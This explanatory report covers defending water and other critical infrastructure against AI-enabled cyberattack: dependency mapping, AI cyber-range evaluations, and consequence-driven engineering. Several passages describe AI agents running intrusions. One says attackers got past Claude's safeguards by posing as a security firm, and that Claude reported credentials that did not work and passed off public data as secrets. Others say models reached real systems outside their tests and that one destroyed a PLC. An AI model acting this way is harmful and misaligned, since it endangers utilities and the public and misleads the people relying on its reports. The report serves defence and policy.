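# Securing critical digital infrastructure against AI-enabled attack: finding and protecting key dependencies

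## What critical systems depend on

Critical infrastructure is the set of systems that a country cannot go long without, such as electricity, water, transport, communications, hospitals and banking. Governments decide which systems are critical by the harm that losing them would cause. *What are dependencies and why should I care?*, a primer for community planners from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines a system as critical if its loss would seriously damage security, the economy, public health or public safety. The United States recognises 16 such sectors, from dams to financial services. Private companies own and run most of this infrastructure, as Andrew Faulhaber of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) notes in *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*.

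The operator of a critical system relies on much that it does not control. A city water department may buy its pump controllers from one company and its billing from another, and let outside engineers connect remotely to make repairs. An attacker who wants to stop the water can break into the department itself or into one of those companies, which might also give access to every other water department the company serves. Defending critical infrastructure therefore starts with knowing what it depends on. This has become more urgent because, as Faulhaber argues, AI may let terrorist groups and individuals mount attacks that previously only states could mount.

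### Computers that control equipment

Information technology (IT) stores, processes and sends information, such as e-mail, payroll records and customer accounts. Operational technology (OT) is the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment, such as railway signals, the heating in an office block or the pumps in a waterworks. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, traces many of the differences between IT and OT to the fact that programs running in OT act directly on the physical world. A wrong command to a valve, unlike a payroll error, can cause a flood before anyone corrects it. OT engineers therefore put safety first, followed by integrity (nobody has altered the data or the commands) and availability (the system keeps running), and then confidentiality.

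Most OT runs on control loops. In a water tank, for example, a sensor measures the level and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with a set point, the level the engineers want, and works out a response. It sends a command to an actuator, the device that does the physical work, in this case a pump. Then the sensor measures again. A loop takes anything from milliseconds to minutes, depending on the process.

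In many plants the controller is a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that switches pumps, valves and other machinery. Staff watch readings and change the controller's set points on a screen called a human-machine interface. If the pumps and tanks are miles apart, a central system known as SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) gathers the readings in one control room and sends commands back out. Staff there know the state of a distant pumping station mostly from their screens.

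Older operational technology (OT) ran on isolated networks and specialized hardware, with protocols rarely used elsewhere. Over time, plants adopted ordinary computers and operating systems, connected their control networks to their office networks, and gave engineers remote access. These changes were convenient, but they removed much of the isolation that had protected the plants.

### Flaws, exploits and patches

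A vulnerability is a weakness that lets somebody make a system do what it should not. NIST's online glossary lists more than a dozen official definitions of the term, and many of them include weaknesses that could be triggered by accident as well as exploited on purpose. The weakness does not have to be in code. A controller that accepts a new program from anyone on its network has a vulnerability, and so does a help desk that resets a password for any caller who sounds convincing.

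Brooklyn College's *Information Security* lecture notes define an exploit as a tool that misuses a vulnerability to attack a system. For a controller that accepts programs without a password, the exploit might be a short script that sends it a program the attacker chose. A patch is a change that removes or reduces the vulnerability, such as an update that makes the controller require a password. Office computers often install patches overnight. In OT, NIST advises engineers to first try each patch on a test system under field conditions, if they can, because a faulty update, like an attack, can stop a pump.

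### Direct and transitive dependencies

CISA defines dependencies as relationships of reliance that must hold for infrastructure to keep working. Its examples fall into four types. A water plant's need for electricity and chemicals is a physical dependency. A fuel terminal that cannot distribute fuel without its accounting and billing computers has a cyber dependency. Gas, electric and water lines that share one strip of land have a geographic dependency, because a single accident can cut all three. A new rule for chemical makers creates a logical dependency for everyone who buys chemicals. *Analysis of Critical Infrastructure Dependencies and Interdependencies*, from Argonne National Laboratory, uses the same four types and also classifies dependencies by direction. Upstream dependencies are what a system needs, downstream dependencies are those that rely on it, and internal dependencies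 are the links inside it.

A system can depend on another indirectly, through several systems in between. NIST describes a hypothetical power company that loses the microwave radio network behind its SCADA system. Without monitoring or control, a large generating unit goes offline and a substation loses power. The resulting imbalance spreads across the grid, and the blackout reaches water treatment works and pipelines that do not use the radio network.

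For security purposes, a dependency is anything outside a system's own function that the system needs or that has access to it, such as a component, supplier, service or key. Access counts because an attacker can exploit it even when the system doesn't rely on whoever holds it. For example, a plant may not need its maintenance contractor for months, but the contractor's login still opens the control network during that time.

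A transitive dependency is a dependency of a dependency, at any depth. The best-known example is Log4j, a free library that Java programs use to log their activity. In December 2021, a flaw in Log4j became public that let attackers run their own code on affected machines. CISA and its partner agencies (2025) explain that Log4j usually came in through another component, so many organisations without a software bill of materials (SBOM) had to search for it by hand. An SBOM is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. In CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), the agencies ask that an SBOM list every component, including transitive dependencies.

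### Six kinds of dependency

An operator's digital dependencies fall into six kinds: equipment, software components, suppliers with remote access, identity and cloud services, cryptography, and AI services. Operators share dependencies of all six kinds, which makes them worthwhile targets for attackers.

*Equipment.* Many plants use the same models of PLC, so an attack that works on one controller tends to work on all others set up the same way. In April 2026, the FBI and CISA's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* warned that a group linked to Iran had been disrupting PLCs in the water, energy and government sectors since at least March. The victims had left their controllers reachable from the internet. The attackers interfered with the controllers' project files and the data on operators' screens, and a few victims suffered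 operational disruption and financial loss. The April warning named one manufacturer, Rockwell Automation, and by July the FBI and CISA had added Schneider Electric and Siemens. A similar campaign that began in November 2023 targeted Unitronics PLCs and compromised at least 75 devices.

*Software components.* A flaw in a shared component may be a flaw in every product that contains it. Log4j was part of thousands of other packages, according to the *CSRB Review* by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and industry experts. The Board found that many companies could not quickly tell where they had the vulnerable code, and it expected unpatched copies to stay in use for years, perhaps a decade or longer.

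*Suppliers with remote access.* An attacker who takes over a supplier's access can reach all the customers that the access opens. Water utilities often leave the programming of their PLCs to an integrator, an engineering firm that installs and maintains control systems. WaterISAC, the US water sector's body for sharing threat information, addressed integrators as well as utilities when it passed on the July warning in *CISA Updates Iranian-Affiliated PLC Targeting Advisory (AA26-097A)* (2026). In office IT, the equivalent supplier is the managed service provider, a company that runs other companies' computers. *Attacker abuses Microsoft Entra ID to target downstream MSP clients* (Jones, 2026) describes an attacker who used valid credentials to reach the clients of such providers in various sectors. The month before, attackers had used one compromised credential for a ConnectWise backup product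 to sign in to 173 Microsoft 365 tenants, each a customer's separate space in the service, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Use Compromised ConnectWise Credential to Sign In to 173 Microsoft 365* (2026).

*Identity and cloud services.* An identity service checks who a user is and passes the answer to other systems. With single sign-on, one login opens e-mail, files, customer records and any other connected system, so a thief who gets the login can open them all too. A gang called ShinyHunters has been attacking healthcare companies this way, and its recent victims include the device maker Medtronic (SC Media, *Health-ISAC warns of ShinyHunters’ increasing attacks on healthcare SSO accounts*, 2026). The gang stole data for extortion, one organisation at a time.

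A flaw in the identity service itself can reach much further. In July 2025, Dirk-jan Mollema, a Dutch security researcher, found one in Microsoft's Entra ID. He wrote in *One Token to rule them all* (2025) that it could have let him compromise every customer's tenant in the world, except probably those in separate national clouds. Microsoft has patched the flaw, according to iTnews' *Actor auth tokens gave Global Admin access across Azure Entra ID tenants*, but it illustrates how much can depend on a single login provider.

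*Cryptography.* Cryptography is easy to forget because operators rarely buy it separately. A digital signature gives assurance that the named party signed something and that nobody has changed it since. A controller that installs only updates signed by its maker depends on the maker keeping its signing key secret and on the mathematics of the signature algorithm. Someone who stole the key could sign a false update for every controller that trusts it, and a serious enough weakness in the algorithm would expose the customers of every maker that uses it.

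*AI services.* If many operators hand part of their work to the same AI model, a fault or compromise at its provider can affect them all at once. *Load-Bearing*, a study by Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says that AI is becoming essential to managing the energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. AI also depends on power, water and telecommunications, and a handful of private companies account for most of the investment in it. There is less evidence of harm from this kind of dependency than from the others. The study's example of an AI control system failing at a water utility and the pipes running dry is hypothetical. *The Invisible Backbone*, by the US policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says that the AI sector is not formally designated as critical infrastructure, so it lacks the asset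 mapping and information sharing that come with that status.

### Failure and compromise

A dependency fails when it stops working, as in a power cut, a cloud outage or a supplier's bankruptcy. It is compromised when an attacker gains control of it, and it may still work normally afterwards.

NIST includes both blocked or delayed messages and false readings among the incidents it expects in operational technology (OT). Blocked or delayed messages can cause loss of view, when staff cannot see the state of the plant, or loss of control, when they cannot command it. A broken cable is enough to cause either, but an attacker may send false readings deliberately, to hide an unauthorised change or to trick staff into causing damage by reacting to a problem that does not exist. The attackers in the 2026 PLC campaign tampered with operators' displays.

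When a system fails, it harms whatever depends on it, but when it is compromised, it can harm anything it has access to, even things that don't depend on it. If a waterworks' maintenance contractor goes out of business, the pumps keep running, at least for a while, but someone who steals the contractor's login can stop them. By contrast, almost everything at the waterworks stops without electricity, but an attacker who controls the power company can't change the chlorine dose.

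Engineers guard against failure with redundancy, such as a second controller that takes over when the main one breaks. Both are unlikely to break by chance at the same time. But identical controllers have the same vulnerabilities, so an attacker who can compromise one can probably compromise the other within hours. NIST warns that the considerable redundancy usually built into SCADA systems may not be enough against a malicious attack.

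### A fictional water utility

The utility in this example and its numbers are fictional. The utility exists to deliver four outcomes. Each has a damage weight, which is a judgement of how much harm losing that outcome would cause relative to losing the others. The weights make it possible to rank the utility's dependencies.

| Outcome | Damage weight | What it needs directly |
|---|---|---|
| Pumping water to customers | 10 | Controller network |
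| Dosing the water with disinfectant | 10 | Controller network |
| Leak alarms | 3 | Monitoring server |
| Billing | 1 | Cloud billing service |

For a water utility, disinfectant dosing matters as much as pumping, because too little lets disease through and too much is harmful. Without leak alarms, the utility loses water and learns about burst mains from its customers, and late bills cost it some money.

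The controller network consists of the PLCs that run the pumps and dosing equipment, and the links between them. The monitoring server collects pressure and flow readings and raises the leak alarms. Its software contains an open-source logging library similar to Log4j. The utility did not choose this library and may not know it is there. The server can also send commands to the controllers, so that staff can close a valve when an alarm goes off.

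The controller network, the monitoring server and the billing service all depend on the same identity service to log people in. An outside integrator programmed the controllers and keeps remote access to them for maintenance. None of the four outcomes depends on the integrator day to day.

This example assumes that when something stops, everything that needs it stops too. In a real plant, the pumps would probably keep running for some time after the logins failed, because PLCs can run their loops with very little human involvement. A real utility would also need electricity and chlorine, which the example leaves out because it covers only digital dependencies. It also leaves out AI services and cryptographic keys, though the utility's logins would depend on cryptography.

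## How AI changes what attackers can do

To stop the pumps at the fictional water utility, an attacker first needs a way in, such as the integrator's remote login. They then have to find out what is on the network, move from machine to machine until they reach the PLCs, and send a harmful command. Until recently, a person had to carry out or direct each step. An AI agent, which is a language model run in a loop with tools, can now do many of these steps in a row. It runs a command, uses the result to choose the next one, and can continue for hours or days.

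With AI agents, attackers need less skill, spend less on each target, can attack more targets at once, and can turn a published flaw into a working attack faster. A foreign intelligence service already employs skilled people, so it mainly gains speed and the ability to attack more targets, while a small gang that has never worked with a programmable logic controller (PLC) gains skill it did not have. According to *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of the annual review by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally but highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of their work.

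### Less skill needed

Researchers use simulated networks called cyber ranges to safely measure how much of a multi-step attack a model can carry out alone. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has built several, including The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The model starts with access to the network, so the range does not test the initial break-in. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range. It succeeded in 6 out of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

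AISI said at the time that it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reported that AISI's test ranges had no active defenders or defensive software and did not penalize models for setting off alarms.

The institute's newest and hardest range, Zero Energy, fixes some of this. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the US security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the design. The corporate, management and research parts of the network each have their own Windows accounts. Staff log in through single sign-on, administrators work from a dedicated machine, and software on the computers looks for malicious activity and blocks it. Unlike The Last Ones, the range has no planted route to the goal. The models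 started on a machine that could reach the network but had no account on it, and AISI told them only to take over the administrator account of the research systems.

AISI gave the task to three OpenAI models. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) gives the overall result, and the times and costs below come from *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026).

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
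|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (older) | None | – | – |

GPT-6 Astra also started a twelfth run, but an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped it, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). AISI wrote in its technical report that the models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen such behaviour on its earlier ranges.

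Several things made Zero Energy easier to attack than a real company with the same protections. AISI had switched off the safeguards that make the public versions of the models refuse to help with hacking. Nobody was watching the network or responding to alerts. Some of Windows' own protections were off because they did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked the patches released since September. A mistake in the range's router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, because they could reach protected services without first taking over the outward-facing machines.

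Other differences probably worked against the models. The range had no real users or old systems, and real attackers often get in through a careless employee or a forgotten server. AISI also expected that larger budgets, better software around the model or a person steering it could improve the results. The overall effect of these differences is hard to judge. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

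Attackers who use the public version of Astra have to get past its safeguards. According to OpenAI's *path to astra*, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of cyber jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into giving help it should refuse. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. An attacker can rephrase a request and try again, although OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

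Irregular's outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, reported slightly less dramatic results. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all of Irregular's network attack simulations, compared with 94% for Sol, and scored 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with Sol's 85%. Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra did solve Zero Energy, which was also hardened, so evaluators evidently differ on what counts as hardened.

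AISI's tests measured what a model does by itself, not how much it helps a human attacker, which is closer to the question of skill. An intrusion in Mexico offers some evidence on this. In January 2026 an unidentified attacker broke into Monterrey's water and drainage utility, as part of a campaign against several Mexican government organisations. The industrial security company Dragos examined the case, and SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* reports that the attacker used AI tools extensively. According to IANS's *Hackers Used Anthropic’s Claude to Target Mexican Water Utility, Researchers Say* (2026), the tools included Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and the group used AI to find routes towards the utility's OT without prior background in such systems. Finding a route is far short of controlling a pump, but GPT-4.1 was nine months old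 by then and much weaker than the models that solved Zero Energy.

### Lower cost per target

The cost of a run on Zero Energy is the price of its tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. Its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). A professional network tester would charge several times the cost of the median run for a single day's work. In another experiment, AISI found that a frontier model could discover a five-step attack for under £150 in tokens. The attack let an ordinary user of a system access other users' work and data. AISI's engineers could follow the path once they saw it, but they thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

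Low attack costs matter most for small operators. Criminals seeking money have a reason to attack when the payoff multiplied by the chance of success exceeds the cost. Suppose a small utility would pay a $20,000 ransom and an attack on it has a 5% chance of working. The attack is then worth $1,000 on average. It would lose money if it took $5,000 of a specialist's time, but at $168 it is profitable even though most attempts fail. (These figures are invented, except the $168.) Many small utilities have relied, knowingly or not, on attacks costing more than they would return.

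Token prices are only part of the cost of an attack. Attackers also have to find targets, hide their tracks, collect the money and avoid arrest, and AI may not make all of those tasks much easier.

Attackers do not necessarily have to pay the leading AI companies. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC attributes part of the fall in costs to hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Anybody can download an open model, also called an open-weight model, and run it on their own computers, where the developer cannot monitor its use or cut off an account. AISI compared open-weight models with the best closed ones on cyber tasks and found a smaller lag than the 6 to 10 months it had measured in 2025. Even at the old lag, open models would match Mythos Preview's April result between October 2026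 and February 2027, but AISI warned against that sort of extrapolation because the comparison does not show whether open models will repeat the most recent jumps.

### More targets at once

A team of human hackers can run only as many intrusions as its members can attend to, while an attacker with a working AI agent can start more copies of it. At the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy, a hundred attacks on similar networks would cost roughly $17,000, and about half would finish within 16 hours. This estimate assumes that the model's provider does not notice and that the attacker has a hundred networks to target.

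The best-known case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted and described in November 2025. Anthropic called the group behind it GTG-1002 and attributed it to the Chinese state. According to Palo Alto Networks' *The Dawn of the Autonomous Agent*, the group's Claude agents "mapped attack surfaces, exploited vulnerabilities, moved laterally and conducted intelligence analysis". Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with people making decisions at a handful of points in each intrusion. The group got past the model's safeguards by posing as a security firm testing defences. It targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

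The attackers got into only a few of the 30 organisations they targeted. Claude sometimes reported credentials that did not work, or presented public information as a secret it had found, so the attackers had to check its results. They also relied mostly on hacking tools that anyone can download. Only Anthropic has the full logs, so outsiders cannot check the percentages it reports. A state could always have attacked 30 organisations by hiring more hackers, but the campaign is evidence that it may no longer need to.

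A year later, less well-resourced attackers seem to be doing something similar. On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks across multiple sectors since September, though it gave no figure. The attackers were using agentic offensive frameworks, software that directs AI agents through an attack. These frameworks were developed for red teaming, in which an organisation has its own systems attacked to find weaknesses. The most prominent at the moment is Artex, which reportedly played a part in an October attack on the European Commission. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. The NCSC says that such frameworks search more exhaustively than people, learn from failure immediately and are cheap to run at scale.

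Running many attacks quickly makes the frameworks noisy on a network and easy to detect. Irregular's results are consistent with this. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on evading detection, barely above its predecessor's 51%, while its other abilities improved. But Paul Shaver, who runs the industrial side of the security firm Armadin, says in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) that agents can already survey a network without necessarily triggering alerts. The NCSC expects that future frameworks may be stealthier. Even a noisy attack can go unnoticed if nobody is monitoring the network, and the fictional utility may well have nobody doing so at night.

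### Less time from a published flaw to a working attack

When a supplier publishes a fix, attackers learn that there was a flaw. The patch window is the time between a flaw becoming known or findable and the operator installing the fix. Attackers want a working exploit before the window closes.

In tests, AI is now very good at turning known vulnerabilities into working exploits. SecurityWeek reported that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in OpenAI's testing on ExploitBench, a benchmark that measures this ability. The benchmark doesn't measure how much sooner real attackers now strike after a flaw becomes public, and there is less evidence on that change than on cost.

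There are also more fixes to install, partly because AI helps to find the flaws. Richard Horne, chief executive of the NCSC, said in November 2026 that major technology providers were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the world's computing, had patched more than a thousand in the previous month (Martin, 2026). An organisation that installs updates overnight can perhaps keep up, but a plant that has to test each patch to avoid stopping a pump will have a longer backlog, and an attacker with an AI agent can work through the same backlog faster.

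Flaws in operational technology (OT) often stay unpatched for years, so writing an exploit days faster may matter less there than in an office. AI could matter more for flaws that attackers used to ignore because the exploit took too much work to write. One of the tests on industrial equipment tried using AI to exploit flaws of this kind.

### Tests on industrial equipment

AISI's Cooling Tower range simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The model succeeded twice as often on The Last Ones, a range with far more steps. This suggests that industrial systems were harder for it, though with ten attempts at each range, the difference could easily be chance.

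By October 2026 the consultancy Booz Allen had better results in an isolated laboratory with real industrial equipment. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that AI models met every objective in eight scenarios. The models did not know the systems beforehand, but they worked around obstacles and moved physical equipment within minutes. In one measurement they got from a compromised machine at the edge of the network to the control network in just over 16 minutes, which could leave staff too little time to notice an intruder and disconnect the plant. As with the AISI ranges, the attack began with a foothold already in place. The laboratory also had no shift engineers who might see a motor start for no reason and go to check it.

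Researchers at the security company Forescout ran a narrower and harder test on a single controller, and published their account in September 2026. They already had a working exploit for one model of PLC made by the German company WAGO, based on a flaw that has been public since 2021, and they tested whether Claude could adapt it to a different WAGO model. Water utilities use PLCs of this kind (Jones, 2026, *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*). Claude had the existing exploit, a copy of the controller's internal software, analysis tools and the physical device to experiment on. It did not have the source code or the debugging tools that would normally show why an attempt had failed.

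Paganini (2026), in *$536 and 8 Hours*, reports that Claude produced two working exploits for a controller, but with a lot of help from the researchers, who steered it out of several dead ends and supplied technical details it needed. The final stage cost $535.74 in fees and took a session of 8 hours 32 minutes, spread over several days. Claude spent most of the session on a single obstacle and, once past it, produced both exploits in 12 minutes. The exploits only made the controller send harmless messages to another computer, to prove that the researchers could run their own code on the controller.

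The researchers then asked Claude for a hidden program that would let them control the PLC remotely. While Claude was exploring the PLC's memory to build it, one of its attempts accidentally overwrote permanent storage and destroyed the device. An AI agent on a real plant's network could cause the same kind of damage, even if the person running it only wanted to look around.

The Forescout test is the best evidence that specialists are still useful to an attacker, but it will soon be out of date. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 for the later stage. That model is older than the ones that solved Zero Energy without help, and nobody has published the same test with the newer models.

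Frenos, an industrial cybersecurity company, tested how well 10 AI models could plan attacks. Its researchers gave the models information about potential targets, such as the software that monitors water treatment, and asked them to work out the steps to achieve a particular objective. In 2,520 of the nearly 17,000 tests, the models tried to construct a complete attack plan. Sabin reports how often some of the models succeeded.

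| Models | Success at complete attack plans |
|---|---|
| Best three of the ten | Roughly 90% |
| Three that Frenos considered to be at the frontier | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Strongest foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Strongest US open-weight model | 5.2% |

Surprisingly, three frontier models did much worse than the best three, and worse than a model that anyone can download. They may have refused some requests, or they may be good at other tasks and poor at this one. Frenos did not name the models, so nobody outside the company can check. The gap means that a general statement such as "frontier models can plan attacks on water systems" is true of some of them and mostly false of others.

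Frenos is also a vendor that benefits from fear of such attacks. More importantly, a model that writes a plausible attack plan has not had to deal with a device that does not respond, a network diagram that is ten years out of date, or a password that somebody changed last week. The Booz Allen test partly fills that gap because its models had to act on real equipment, but it involved only eight scenarios. On the other hand, Frenos's set-up was fairly simple, and Harry Thomas, one of the company's founders, said that better software around the models could have given them more of an edge.

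### AI-written scripts against Siemens controllers

In August 2026, five US agencies (the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) warned of an "active threat" to Siemens S7 controllers, which are widely used. Their advisory, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, is the most official account of attackers using AI against industrial equipment.

The agencies describe a fairly simple method. The attackers search internet scanning services, which keep records of devices connected to the internet, for Siemens PLCs that are reachable from outside and run outdated software or have weak protection. Some of these devices still have default login settings or hardly any authentication. The attackers use AI to write scripts from public information about the controllers and their known vulnerabilities, and they disguise the scripts as legitimate monitoring tools. The scripts can read and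 change a controller's memory, its configuration and the program that runs the machinery. The sectors the attackers target most include energy, water, chemicals, food and manufacturing.

The agencies assess that the activity is "likely" long-term reconnaissance, meant to develop the attackers' abilities and prepare for later disruption. The attackers have read and written data on controllers, and the agencies think this could be scouting, testing, or preparation for an attack. The agencies list damage that could follow, such as unsafe plant conditions and broken equipment, but do not report that any has happened.

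In the advisory, the agencies do not name an attacker, victim or AI model, or explain how they know that AI wrote the scripts. It is therefore unclear whether the attackers are the Iranian-linked group in the FBI and CISA's earlier warnings. It is also unclear how much the AI contributed. The agencies say that AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time that such tools require, but they do not estimate how long the scripts would have taken to write without it. Most of the mitigations they recommend, such as taking controllers off the internet and setting passwords, would have been good advice ten years ago.

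The advisory adds that where integrators have remote access to PLCs, the owners may not realise that their systems are exposed. The fictional utility's managers might read the warning, check the equipment they know about and conclude that they are safe, while a connection that the integrator set up for its own convenience leaves a controller open to the internet.

### The sceptical case

Some people in security think the attention to AI distracts from older problems. They argue that most intrusions still start with mistakes the victim could have prevented, that physical damage takes knowledge of the machinery, and that exposed PLCs were easy to attack long before AI.

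There is good evidence that many attacks succeed because of preventable mistakes. The NCSC says of the recent wave of attacks that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and that best practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. During security evaluations in the summer of 2026, AI models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems outside the tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials, according to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*.

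Until recently, sceptics could also point to the lack of a surge in attacks. On 3 November, British officials said that experts had not seen a rise in exploitation to match the number of flaws being found. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Both statements might be true if attackers are using AI for intrusions they would have attempted anyway, but the sceptics' argument on this point is now weaker.

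The claim about preventable mistakes is also compatible with AI being a serious problem. If a forgotten login had only a small chance each year of being noticed by an attacker, many organisations got away with having one. An agent that tries every possible way in makes the same mistake much riskier. The sceptics are right that fixing the basics is the most useful thing an operator can do, but AI has made it more urgent. Zero Energy also raises a doubt about whether the basics are enough, since the models got into a network where AISI had left no deliberate weakness. It is only a doubt because the models were helped by the router mistake and faced no defenders.

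The claim about knowledge of the machinery has better support. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes the security company Kaspersky's review of roughly 40 attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026. Most used familiar methods such as phishing and ransomware. The few that reached the machinery differed mainly in whether the attacker understood it well enough to break it. At an Israeli food producer, an intruder who evidently knew something about refrigeration took over valves in the cooling system and destroyed the compressors by flooding them with liquid carbon dioxide. Engineers needed most of a week to rebuild the system.

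Capable groups have been collecting this kind of knowledge for some time, with or without AI. Process Online's *OT cyber adversaries increasing real-world impact* (2026) reports that Dragos found one group, KAMACITE, systematically mapped control loops across US infrastructure throughout 2025. AI models could plausibly shorten that work, since they can read manuals and interpret controller programs, and Thomas of Frenos expects them to help attackers map industrial systems quietly once inside. The Booz Allen result is consistent with this. However, making equipment move is much easier than making it destroy itself, and none of these tests shows a model designing a specific kind of physical damage to a plant it had not seen before.

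How much protection this gives depends on what the attacker wants. To poison the fictional utility's customers, an attacker would have to change the dose, hide the change from the staff and know how the safety systems would respond. Turning off the pumps has the same damage weight, 10, but requires only a shutdown command. An attacker who doesn't care what happens needs even less knowledge, as the destroyed WAGO controller shows. Industrial systems can also be so sensitive to unexpected traffic that even a failed attack might disrupt them.

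Attackers did not need AI to attack exposed PLCs. The Unitronics campaign started in 2023, before AI agents could do much. If a controller is on the internet with no password, AI saves an attacker perhaps an afternoon. It probably makes a bigger difference against controllers that have a password and a known flaw that has been too awkward to exploit. Forescout drew this conclusion from its own test, and advised infrastructure operators not to dismiss a flaw in an OT device merely because exploiting it looks difficult today.

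The NCSC seems to think operators have little time to act on such advice. The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026) reports that in November the agency told Britain to prepare for such an attack within that time, and said China was probably the country best equipped to carry one out.

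## From the worst outcomes to a list of dependencies

No operator can secure every device, account and supplier in two years. One way to choose what to secure is to start with the outcomes the operator most needs to prevent and work backwards to what an attacker would have to control to cause them. Engineers at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, developed a method for this called Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering (CCE). Oberhaus (2025), in *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering*, writes that years of work on energy infrastructure had convinced them that nobody could patch every vulnerability. They started CCE in 2016 with $300,000 of the laboratory's own money and first tried it with the electricity company Florida Power and Light.

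According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Consequence-Driven Cyber-Informed Engineering*, a team should begin by assuming that a skilled and determined attacker will get into any network they target. In *CCE Phase 1*, Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel (2020) also assume that the attacker already has every password, understands the process well enough to damage it, and can pay for any equipment or expertise the attack needs. The team therefore spends little time on how likely an attack is and concentrates on how bad the result would be.

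In 2020 few attackers other than governments fitted that description, but AI agents are making parts of it realistic for others.

CCE has four phases, and each uses what the one before it produced.

| Phase | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence prioritisation | The operator's essential services, and the damage it could not withstand | A short list of high-consequence events |
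| System-of-systems analysis | The short list of events | A description of the systems, suppliers and documents behind each event |
| Consequence-based targeting | The description | Attack scenarios, and the choke points they share |
| Mitigations and protections | The scenarios and choke points | Changes for senior managers to approve |

### Choosing and scoring the events

Consequence prioritisation needs engineers as well as security staff. They first agree on a damage threshold and which systems to examine. In one of the laboratory's examples, the team considers any outage tied to a company's transmission lines or substations that would cost more than $1 million to repair. The team then lists events that would exceed the threshold, drawing on past accidents and natural disasters as well as known cyberattacks, and removes any that a cyberattack could not cause.

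Freeman and colleagues suggest looking for events in three places. The first is choke points in the physical system, such as a pipeline that feeds several gas-fired power stations. The second is technology the operator uses everywhere. If an attacker disabled the same model of controller at every site, the operator might not have enough staff to replace them all. The third is functions that depend on automation because people could not react quickly enough.

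Next the team scores each event against six criteria. It gives 0 for an inconsequential effect, 1 for low, 3 for medium and 5 for high, and multiplies each score by a weight. The thresholds below are slightly shortened from the laboratory's example for an electricity company.

| Criterion | Weight | Low (1) | Medium (3) | High (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area affected | 3 | Under 300 MW of demand unserved | 301 to 1,500 MW | Over 1,500 MW |
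| Duration | 3 | Under 1 day | 1 to 5 days | 5 days or more |
| Attack breadth | 3 | Staff can recover with what they have | Recovery needs extra people or time | Many scattered devices, recovery time unknown |
| System integrity | 2 | Owner trusts the restored system | Owner lacks the resources to restore trust | Owner can restore the system but not trust it |
| Safety | 2 | Risk on site only | Definite risk off site | Risk includes loss of life |
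| Cost | 1 | Well within the company's means | Finances take years to recover | Possible bankruptcy |

The severity score is the total as a percentage of the maximum:

severity = 100 × (sum of weight × score) ÷ (5 × sum of weights)

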